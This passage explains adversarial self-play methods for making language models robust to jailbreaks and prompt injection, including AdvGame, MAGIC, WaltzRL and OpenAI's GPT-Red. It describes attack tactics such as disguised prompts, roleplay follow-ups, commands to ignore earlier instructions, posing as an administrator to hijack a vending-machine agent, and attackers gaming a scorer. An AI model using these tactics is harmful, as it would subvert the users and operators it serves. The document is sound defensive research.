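The first term exists only because the attacker and defender share weights. It is negative if training the two roles changes the weights in opposite directions, so that training the defender makes the model a worse attacker. It is positive if the changes are in similar directions, for instance because both roles benefit from a better understanding of what makes a request harmful. The second term is how much any attacker loses when its opponent improves.

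La Malfa and colleagues expect the conflict between the two roles to dominate, leaving the model with a compromise that makes it poor at both. Wen and colleagues raise a similar objection. The algebra doesn't prove that this will happen, though, because a large network that receives different instructions for each role may be able to keep the roles mostly separate.

Liu and colleagues' own results show signs of interference. In a sample of attack attempts from the second half of training, Llama refused to write the attack 25% of the time, compared with 7% for the copy with its refusals removed. Liu and colleagues think Llama's original safety training carries over to the attacker through the shared weights. The three Qwen models refused about 0.1% of the time or less, so this form of interference depends heavily on the starting model.

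### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the weights of a single base model and trains a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the base model's layers, a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Updating the defender's adapter leaves the attacker's unchanged, so the two roles affect each other only through the prompts and replies they exchange. Each adapter adds only about 1% to 3% to the number of weights, so this takes far fewer computing resources than training two full models.

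They trained adapters for the three Qwen models and compared them with Self-RedTeam. The 3B model clearly improved, with 72% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts working against it, compared with 89% for Self-RedTeam. The larger models had mixed results, and Self-RedTeam did slightly better on this test at both sizes. Self-RedTeam also did much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. With the 14B model, for example, 66% of the disguised prompts worked, compared with 37% in Liu and colleagues' tests.

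The case for separating the two roles rests more on the attackers' results. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the replies gave real help. They tested the attackers first on the original Qwen model, then in cross-play, where each attacker faced the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Success against the original model | Success against the other method's defender |
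|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| Separate adapters, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7B | 9% | 6% |
| Separate adapters, 7B | 24% | 18% |

The attackers with their own adapters succeeded about two to three times as often as the Self-RedTeam attackers against the same original model, a difference too large to put down to chance. Their attacks were also longer, averaging 251 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 7B, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam, and they more often hid the request inside a plausible setting such as research or safety training. Part of the gap at 3B arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write an attack and instead produced instructions like "make the prompt more detailed".

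La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the cross-play results that the defenders with shared weights are much more permissive, but the two kinds of defender faced different attackers. Comparing each attacker's success with its success against the original model allows for this. At 7B, Self-RedTeam's defender cut its opponent's success by a quarter, from 24% to 18%, and the defender with its own adapter cut its opponent's by a third, from 9% to 6%. With 100 requests, the difference between those two cuts could easily be chance. At 3B, the cuts were about a half and two thirds, respectively. So most of the gap in cross-play seems to come from the stronger attackers, and there is less evidence that training against them produced better defenders.

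The two setups also differ in more than sharing. Self-RedTeam trains all of a model's weights at one learning rate, while the other setup trains small adapters and gives the defender's three times the learning rate of the attacker's. A fairer test of sharing would compare two adapters with a single one used for both roles, at the same settings. The adapters were also sometimes unstable. Some runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a string of exclamation marks. One 7B run was working normally after 50 steps, but after 100 it complied with only 3% of harmless requests.

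Other developers avoid the problem by using a separate, complete model as the attacker. Wen and colleagues do this, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red.

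## Separate attackers and defenders with different goals

When the attacker and defender are separate models, training one can't damage the other's weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate them: a model that writes good attacks when given the right instructions is already unsafe, since a user could supply those instructions. The paper also drops the assumption that the two players have exactly opposite goals. In its game, AdvGame, both players can do badly in the same round.

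### The gibberish problem

As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites harmful and harmless seed prompts. The defender should comply with the harmless ones and deflect the harmful ones by engaging with the subject and offering safe information related to it. The judge is told to score a flat refusal as a mediocre deflection, at 3 to 5 out of 10, and a good deflection at 8 to 10.

If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, a prompt that made the defender produce gibberish would be a complete success for the attacker, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Such prompts may be much easier to find than ones that draw out dangerous instructions, and training on them teaches the defender little about real attacks. Paulus and colleagues argue that training with these opposing rewards wouldn't get close to an equilibrium.

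They give the attacker the defender's two standards, but swapped:

| Seed prompt | Defender earns reward for | Attacker earns reward if the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting | Complies |
| Harmless | Complying | Deflects |

The attacker now has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and neither player gets any reward for gibberish. If a reply's scores for compliance and deflection always added up to the same total, the game would still be constant-sum. This change in goals only matters for replies that score badly on both.

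How much this problem matters depends on the judge. In Self-RedTeam, WildGuard would probably label gibberish as a harmless answer. The defender gets full marks for a harmless answer to a harmless prompt, so the attacker would gain nothing by provoking gibberish with such prompts. The problem arises when the judge also grades the quality of the reply.

### One training step in AdvGame

1. The attacker receives a seed, labelled harmful or harmless, and writes two new versions of it.
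2. A judge model checks whether each version is faithful to the seed's meaning. An unfaithful version loses to a faithful one, and if both are unfaithful, the algorithm skips the seed.
3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful version. It sees neither the seed nor the label.
4. For each version, the judge looks at the two replies side by side and picks the better one, by the defender's standard.
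5. The judge compares the winning replies to the two versions by the attacker's standard, which decides the better attack.
6. Both models learn to make the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

The faithfulness check stops the attacker from getting compliance by rewriting a harmful request as a harmless one. The judge compares pairs because language models are poor at scoring single replies consistently, and a ranking doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts. Because step 5 uses the winning replies, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one.

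The update in step 6 uses a method called direct preference optimisation. It gives each text y an implied score of

β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives the text, π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is 0.1. The loss is −log( 1/(1 + e^−d) ), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This is the same formula that reward models use to predict human preferences, and it builds in the penalty for drifting from the original model. For example, if training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, d is only 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that the winner is better is 53%. A smaller β would allow more drift. The penalty also keeps the attacker writing readable language, so the defender gets no practice against strings of nonsense characters.

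The models that generate the prompts and replies use running averages of the weights over recent updates, so they change more smoothly than the models in training. Paulus and colleagues also use these averaged models as the finished attacker and defender.

### The argument for a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Take one rewritten prompt and its seed. The defender maximises its average reward minus β times its drift from the original model, and only one policy does this:

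π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

R(y) is the reward for reply y, and ∝ means the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The formula doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends this prompt, so one can work out the defender's best policy first. The attacker then faces a known defender, and a formula of the same kind gives the attacker a single best policy too. This uniqueness depends on the penalty, because without it a defender with two equally good replies could mix them in any proportion.

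An equilibrium with this penalty still isn't perfectly safe, because the odds of a harmful reply never reach zero. If a harmful reply scores 1 less than a safe one and β is 0.1, those odds fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, compared with the original model.

The argument also assumes that a policy can set its replies to each prompt independently, but in a real network, an update for one prompt changes the replies to others. It further assumes that the judge's preferences reflect an underlying score for each reply. Paulus and colleagues built a variant that doesn't need this second assumption, and it performed about as well.

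A more serious difficulty is that the equilibrium defender receives the seed and its label, while the trained defender receives only the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker sometimes turns a burglar's request and a locksmith's request into the same question about locks. The trained defender's best reply then depends on how often the question comes from each, and so on the attacker's policy. One can no longer solve for the defender first, and the proof of uniqueness fails. Paulus and colleagues note that the trained defender has to infer the label from the prompt, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

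### How AdvGame performed

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them with the original models and with Self-RedTeam.

| Test | Qwen: original, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame | Llama: original, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts that worked | 69.6%, 41.1%, 8.5% | 58.6%, 11.5%, 6.4% |
| PAIR attacks that worked | 45.0%, 37.2%, 7.2% | 42.5%, 23.7%, 9.1% |
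| GCG attacks that worked | 61.6%, 23.4%, 25.3% | 42.8%, 25.3%, 24.4% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100%, 98.4%, 94.4% | 98.8%, 72.8%, 69.9% |
| General helpfulness (Arena-Hard) | 55.5, 52.2, 61.3 | 33.6, 13.6, 41.0 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, and also became more helpful on Arena-Hard. It had no clear advantage against GCG, which uses the model's weights to build strings of characters that trigger a harmful answer. This is to be expected, since AdvGame trains against an attacker that writes only natural language.

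The results for Llama are less impressive. The trained model refused 30% of the disguised harmless prompts. Of the DAN ("Do Anything Now") jailbreaks, which people had shared online, 42% still worked, compared with 49% before training. Paulus and colleagues blame the refusals on a weak attacker, which rarely wrote harmless prompts that looked suspicious enough to be useful for training. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama should be read with some caution, because Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy. That copy answered 73% of the disguised harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues' version answered 94% in their own tests.

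The team then removed parts of the method from the Qwen version, one at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that worked.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

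The learning attacker helped, but less than the side-by-side judge or the averaging. Most of AdvGame's lead may therefore come from better training methods rather than the game. Averaging doesn't always help. When Paulus and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on numerical scores instead of preferences, adding averaging raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22% to 56%.

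None of these experiments tests the swapped rewards alone. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the version most similar to it, which uses numerical scores. On Qwen, 22% of the WildJailbreak attacks worked against this version, compared with 41% against Self-RedTeam. But this version also has separate models and a different judge, so the main support for the swap is the argument about gibberish.

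### A best reply to every prompt

In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues also use two models, but they keep the rewards almost exactly opposite and change the definition of equilibrium instead. The attacker moves first and the defender replies after seeing the prompt, so MAGIC requires a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's policy is a best response to every possible prompt. A Nash equilibrium requires this only for the prompts the attacker sends.

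Their theorem assumes only that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. Harmful replies score below 0. For any given prompt, M is the highest score a reply can get.

1. The fallback scores at least 0, so M is at least 0.
2. The defender could give a reply worth M every time, so a best response has to average M.
3. No reply scores above M, so a policy that sometimes gives a lower-scoring reply averages less than M.
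4. Every reply the defender might give therefore scores exactly M, and none is harmful.

In the earlier example about storing cleaning products, this means the defender has to give the good advice every time instead of mixing it with dangerous advice.

The attacker's reward doesn't appear in this proof, so the guarantee would hold even for an attacker with different goals. The stronger conclusion comes from a stronger assumption about the defender. The defender still trains only on the prompts it receives, and the attacker must make those prompts varied enough that the defender also replies well to prompts it hasn't seen.

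Wen and colleagues found that ordinary models often refused to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on thousands of examples in 20 styles, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then took turns learning for 15 steps while the other was frozen. The defender gained 1 for a harmless reply and lost 1 for a harmful one. It gained another 0.5 if its choice to refuse or answer matched the seed's label, and lost 0.5 if it didn't. The attacker is instructed to preserve the seed's meaning, but the published reward has no term for this. An attacker could therefore increase its reward by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request, since the defender would lose 0.5 for rightly refusing it.

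With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of disguised WildJailbreak prompts that worked fell from 70% to 20%, compared with 44% for Self-RedTeam. The model still answered 97% of the disguised harmless prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 25%. In AdvGame, it fell from 45% to 7% on the same starting model, which suggests a stronger defence, although the two teams ran the attack with different settings. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, fell only from 95% to 85% when it had ten strategies to try.

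The learning attacker mostly helped by reducing needless refusals. A defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted more of the disguised harmful prompts than the full version did, with 13% getting through. But it answered 81% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the full version, and it was clearly less helpful in general. A defender trained on plain prompts with no attacker refused half of the disguised harmless prompts, and its training had included no harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

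### Conversations as a Stackelberg game

AdvGame and MAGIC train on single prompts. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a whole conversation. At each turn, the defender commits to accepting, rejecting or redirecting the request, and the attacker sees the response before choosing a follow-up. If the attacker ever succeeds, it gets 1 and the defender gets −1; otherwise both get 0.

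In their example, the attacker asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot3000. Accepting loses at once, and rejecting is safe. If the defender redirects, by declining and offering a safer tip, the attacker can ask how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. Accepting that follow-up loses the game after all. Working backwards from the end shows that the redirection was safe only if the defender would also handle the follow-up. This matters for AdvGame, which rewards exactly this sort of redirection but never trains on what comes next. (Han and Zhu's payoffs include nothing for being helpful, so rejecting everything is again optimal.)

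Nobody can search every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu propose a defender that simulates attacks close to the current one. Because a slight rewording of a blocked prompt could still work, the defender treats the prompt as secure only if the average success rate of similar prompts is also below a small threshold.

### Training the evaluator as well

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model that learns to evaluate the replies. The attacker, defender and evaluator start as copies of the same model and train in turn. The defender gets 1 for a safe and helpful reply, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe reply. The attacker is rewarded for beating several models at once and keeping the meaning of the original request, and penalized when an attack resembles its earlier successes. The evaluator learns from labels chosen by a vote among other models, so it is not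 rewarded for helping either side win.

With Qwen3 14B, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, and reasoning scores barely changed. The evaluator's accuracy rose only from 97.0% to 98.2% at that size. At 8B it rose from 55% to 64%, which is still a poor basis for rewards.

Tan and colleagues' best evidence for letting the opponents learn is that it made the attacks more varied. On a scale where higher means more varied, the full method scored 0.588. Removing the penalty for repetition lowered the score to 0.514, while training the attacker without the other two models lowered it to 0.156. With both changes, the score fell to 0.004 because the attacker kept reusing fixed templates. Those templates beat one weak model 98% of the time, but worked less than 3% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B.

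### Rewarding a second model for helping

WaltzRL, the system in *The Alignment Waltz*, pairs a conversation model with a feedback model and has no attacker. The conversation model replies to prompts from a fixed collection, which includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The feedback model labels each reply as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or neither. If it finds a problem, it writes a comment, and the conversation model revises its reply once.

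The conversation model gets 1 for a reply with neither fault and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

α · (R_after − R_before) · L + λ · L + γ · F

R_before and R_after are the conversation model's rewards before and after the revision. L is 1 if the feedback model's labels are right and 0 if not, F is 1 if its format is right and 0 if not, and the Greek letters are weights. When the labels are right, a comment that fixes a bad reply adds α to the feedback model's reward, and one that spoils a good reply subtracts α. Without the condition that the labels be right, they became less accurate during training. The feedback model first trains alone. Both models then train together, with λ set to 0 because by then most replies are fine and the feedback model could score well on labels by always approving.

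These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| System | Disguised harmful prompts that worked | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Two models, no training | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Only the feedback model trained | 8.1% | 22.4% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

The content of the comments also matters. When the researchers gave an untrained conversation model the correct labels in a standard sentence, it still refused 28% of the borderline prompts. A model seems to need a reason before answering a prompt that looks risky. In WaltzRL, both models remain in use after training, so an attack has to get past both. The feedback model called for a revision on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, which limits the delay.

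No published study seems to compare cooperative and adversarial training on equal terms. *The Alignment Waltz* doesn't test an adversarially trained model, and Paulus and colleagues discuss WaltzRL without giving figures for it. The two methods' separate results look similar, with 4.6% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts working against WaltzRL and 6.4% against AdvGame's version of Llama. But the untrained Llama model failed on 39% of these prompts in one paper and 59% in the other, so the two tests can't have been equally hard. WaltzRL also trained on disguised prompts from the same collection as the test, while AdvGame's attacker had to generate its own disguises. And the WaltzRL tests used only fixed sets of prompts, not attacks like PAIR that adapt to the model.

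A fair comparison would use the same starting model, seed prompts and judge for both systems, and attack both adaptively. It would also have to give the adversarially trained defender a second model to check its replies, or remove WaltzRL's.

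## Whether adversarial training settles, cycles or collapses

The theorems about Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC describe how the models would behave in equilibrium, but none shows that training reaches one. The attacker and defender can instead keep cycling through strategies in response to each other. The attacker can also collapse onto one kind of attack, so that the defender learns to resist little else. Mathematicians worked out decades ago how to stop cycling in small games. For large language models, the evidence is mostly experimental, and the largest experiment is OpenAI's GPT-Red.

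### How two learners go round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose instead that the players take turns learning the best response to the other's current choice. If the first player starts with rock, the second learns paper. The first then learns scissors, the second learns rock, and after six changes both are back where they started. Each change turned a losing player into a winning one, so anyone watching only the rewards would have seen successful learning.

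Neural networks learn in small steps, but this doesn't solve the problem. In a standard example, one player chooses a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other chooses y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, since at any other point at least one player has something to gain. If both players take a step of 0.1 in the direction that helps them, the new values are

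x′ = x − 0.1y

y′ = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0) they move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and so on around the equilibrium. The squared distance from the equilibrium after a step is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 (x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. It grows by 1% a step. A full lap takes about 63 steps, and by the end of it the players are 37% further away than they were at the start. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. If the players take turns, so that the second one responds to the new x, they stop drifting outwards but still circle for ever. (MAGIC also trains its two models in turn, though a game between language models needn't behave like this one.)

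### Averaging past strategies

When the players take turns, each round adds 0.1x to y, so the sum of the x values is the total change in y divided by 0.1. Starting from (1, 0), y stays roughly between −1 and 1, so the sum stays roughly between −10 and 10. After 1,000 rounds, the average x is therefore within about 0.01 of 0. The average y shrinks in a similar way, so the averages approach the equilibrium even though x and y never settle.

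Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses averages directly. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In the earlier game of the guard and two attacks, for example, both players keep switching, but the share of rounds in which the defender guards A approaches three quarters. The result can fail outside zero-sum games, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which the averages cycle too.

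The guarantee applies to the average strategy, not the latest one. To play the average, a developer would have to save many versions of a model and pick one at random for each conversation. AdvGame instead averages the networks' weights, which is not equivalent because a network with averaged weights may behave unlike any of the original networks.

A random mixture also has a weakness as a safety measure, because a user can draw from it repeatedly. If one in ten saved versions is vulnerable to some attack, a user who starts 20 conversations has an 88% chance of getting a vulnerable version at least once.

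### Adding best responses to a population

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003. Each player starts with a short list of strategies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists. It then searches all the strategies in the full game for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and adds it to that player's list. It repeats these steps until neither player has a response that does better than its current mixture.

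Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. With rock and paper available, both always choose paper, so both add scissors. The equilibrium is now an equal mixture of the three. No strategy beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

Each round either ends the process or adds at least one new strategy, and a finite game has a limited number of them, so the process must end. When it does, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. In the worst case, the lists may have to include every strategy.

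Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles in 2017, adapting the method to games too large for exact calculation. The algorithm trains each new policy with reinforcement learning and plays the saved policies against one another to fill in a table of average payoffs. It uses this table to choose the mixture of opponents that the next policy trains against. A new attacker therefore has to do well against a range of defenders, and old defenders stay in the mixture as long as they are useful.

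### Penalising drift from a reference

The third remedy is to change the rewards so that circling costs something. In the xy game, suppose each player also pays a penalty for moving away from 0, of τx²/2 for one player and τy²/2 for the other, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, each step now multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − 0.1τ)² + 0.01

This is 1.01 without a penalty and about 0.99 with τ = 0.1, so even a small penalty turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

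Here the penalty pulls the players towards the equilibrium, but in practice nobody knows where that is. For a language model, the penalty usually pulls towards a reference that is the model before training. If the penalty in this game pulls x towards 1 instead of 0, the players settle at about x = 0.01 and y = 0.10 when τ = 0.1, and at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 when τ = 1. A strong penalty stops the circling quickly, but the players end up further from the equilibrium of the original game.

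One way to avoid this is to wait for the players to settle, make the point where they settle the new reference, and repeat. With τ = 1, each repetition halves the squared distance to the original equilibrium. Julien Perolat and colleagues proved in 2021 that a method of this kind converges in two-player zero-sum games, under idealised conditions. DeepMind then used it to train DeepNash, a program that reached expert level at the board game Stratego.

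### Which guarantees carry over to large networks

Strictly speaking, none of the convergence proofs applies to games between large language models. The double oracle method must eventually run out of strategies, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token replies, so this guarantee is of no practical use. Reinforcement learning also finds a good response, not necessarily the best one. If every trained response came within ε of the best possible, the population method would stop within about ε of an equilibrium, but nobody can measure ε for a language model.

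The penalty is the easiest of the three remedies to use, and Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both include one. But the proof for the penalty and AdvGame's proof of uniqueness both treat the replies to different prompts as independent. In a real network, training can stop at a point where no small change helps either player, although a large one would.

Developers can still test for equilibrium by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. In equilibrium, an attacker can't gain by changing its strategy, so if the new attacker succeeds more often than the old one, the original pair was not in equilibrium. If the new attacker does no better, the test is inconclusive, because the defender may be strong or the search for a better attacker may have been too weak.

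### Reading a cross-play table

Developers can learn more through cross-play, in which every attacker saved during training plays every saved defender. The table below gives made-up attack success rates for three training runs, each with an attacker and a defender saved early, midway and late. Each cell lists the attacker's success rates against the early, middle and late defenders, in that order.

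| Attacker | Run with progress | Run with cycling | Run with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50%, 20%, 5% | 50%, 10%, 90% | 50%, 20%, 70% |
| Middle | 80%, 50%, 20% | 90%, 50%, 10% | 80%, 50%, 20% |
| Late | 95%, 80%, 50% | 10%, 90%, 50% | 95%, 80%, 50% |

During training, each attacker meets only the defender of its own time, so in all three runs the developers would see a steady success rate of 50%. The runs look very different when attackers are matched with defenders from other times. With progress, every attacker and every defender does worse against later opponents. With cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, the late attacker beats the middle defender but almost always loses to the early one, and the early attacker beats the late defender.

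The run with forgetting differs from the run with progress only in the late defender's failure rate against the early attacker, which is 70%. The middle defender had mostly learned to resist that attacker's attacks, but they then disappeared from training, so the defender got no more practice against them. The natural remedy is to mix old attackers back into training.

Cross-play can't reveal a weakness that none of the saved attackers exploits. It also doesn't show how varied the attacks are, since an attacker with a single method that works on every defender would still score very well.

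### The training loop of GPT-Red

OpenAI had been working on making attacks more varied before GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by rewarding the attacker for variety as well as success. GPT-Red relies more on varied opponents.

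Wallace and colleagues describe one round of its training in seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, with a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as the text of an email that the defender is about to read, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time. The practice attempts don't count.
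4. The system checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. It inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. It works out the rewards, which depend on whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The practice attempts in step 3 make a large difference. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that could use them to revise its work with one that made the same number of separate attempts. The attacker that could revise succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. It can learn from each failure, much as a human attacker does. In one example, GPT-Red narrowed down a secret number by asking about a range of possibilities at a time.

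The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training also included some ordinary tasks to preserve skills such as following instructions. That skill was useful because the attacker had to obey restrictions on what it could change.

### The threat model and validity checks

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change. GPT-Red could change a single response from one of the defender's tools or a small number of unimportant files. It couldn't change privileged files, such as the one in which users keep standing instructions for an agent. It usually had access to the user's latest message and the original text it would replace. It also had a limited number of tries against the defender, after which it sometimes had access to everything the defender had done, and often to the token probabilities too. Most outsiders would have less access, so in this respect the defenders faced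 a harder test than in normal use.

Without such limits, the attacker could earn reward by changing parts of the task that no real attacker controls. Programs and language models therefore checked, for example, each attack's length and whether it matched the format of the tool it came from. If the attacker replaced an image, the new image had to keep the facts the defender needed for its task.

The rewards varied with the kind of attack. In direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. A program could often check the result, for instance by searching the reply for a secret number, and one player's success was usually the other's failure. With attacks hidden in emails or web pages, neither player succeeded if the defender resisted the attack but failed at its task.

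A smaller part of the training used jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The judge scored how close each reply came to the most harmful answer possible, and one player tried to raise the score while the other tried to lower it. The checks rejected conversations that no real user would have. They also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a translation or another superficial change, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

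Attackers still found ways to exploit the scoring. In one task, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this one. A defender trained on such cases would learn the program's quirks but not much about security.

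### What kept the attacks varied

In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse, using only a narrow class of attacks. Including many defenders reduced the problem, especially when they were robust to different types of attack. Suppose half of the defenders resist one kind of attack and half resist another. An attacker that always uses the same kind can win at most half of its games, while one that uses the practice attempts in each round to find out which defender it is facing can win them all.

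Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders. When an attack succeeded against one defender, they tried it on the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of the particular opponent it faced.

They also studied the learning process in smaller runs, where an attacker without the usual safety training used direct injections against a model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new kind of attack and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, while attacks that imitated the defender's reasoning appeared later.

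This pattern could have been another case of going round in circles, but the cross-play results suggest otherwise. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside their training also rose fairly steadily. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good mainly against its own opponent, did worse against other defenders, and was more prone to mode collapse. (They describe this last experiment without giving figures.)

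The smaller runs also compared three sources of attacks for training a defender:

- a frozen language model with instructions to write attacks
- the same kind of model with the ability to practise on the defender
- an attacker that learned during training

The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence that a learning opponent helps than Self-RedTeam's, because the frozen attackers here also wrote new attacks. But the comparison covers direct injections, where a program can check the result. It doesn't show that the same would happen if the judge were another language model that makes errors.

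### How strong the attacker became

OpenAI tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. It had not trained on these scenarios or goals. Wallace and colleagues add in their paper that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

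OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### GPT-5.6 and the models after it

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red after GPT-Red had finished training. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker that had adapted to its predecessors, up to GPT-5.5, but not to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way for several previous models. Over several releases, this process is a little like the double oracle method, in that each side responds to what the other has produced so far, but nobody calculates an equilibrium mixture.

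Wallace and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to material they had left out of it. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests.

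GPT-5.6 did better in a new exercise based on the 2025 competition, in which GPT-Red could practise on each model before attacking. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. Resistance to attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. These models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. The exercise also left out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected, and it didn't get its results by refusing legitimate requests.

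Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. They also note that some of the tests contain mislabelled or ambiguous cases, so no model could score 100% on them. They say that robustness "remains far from solved".

OpenAI has since published more results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. An August update gave more exact figures for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

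OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model trained with a further developed version of the same approach. The model failed on 0.21% of these hidden attacks, an eighteenfold improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, and resisted 99.99% of direct injections. When a model almost never fails a test, the test can't show much further progress, and an attacker training against that model gets very little reward to learn from.

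Astra's measured improvement was smaller against outside attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its own competitions on Astra. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a threefold improvement, whereas the improvement on the internal attacks was eighteenfold. The two tests count attempts differently, but some of the gap is probably because the internal attacks come from the same family as those used in training. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved against multi-turn jailbreaks, one of GPT-Red's weaker areas, from attackers quite unlike those in its training.

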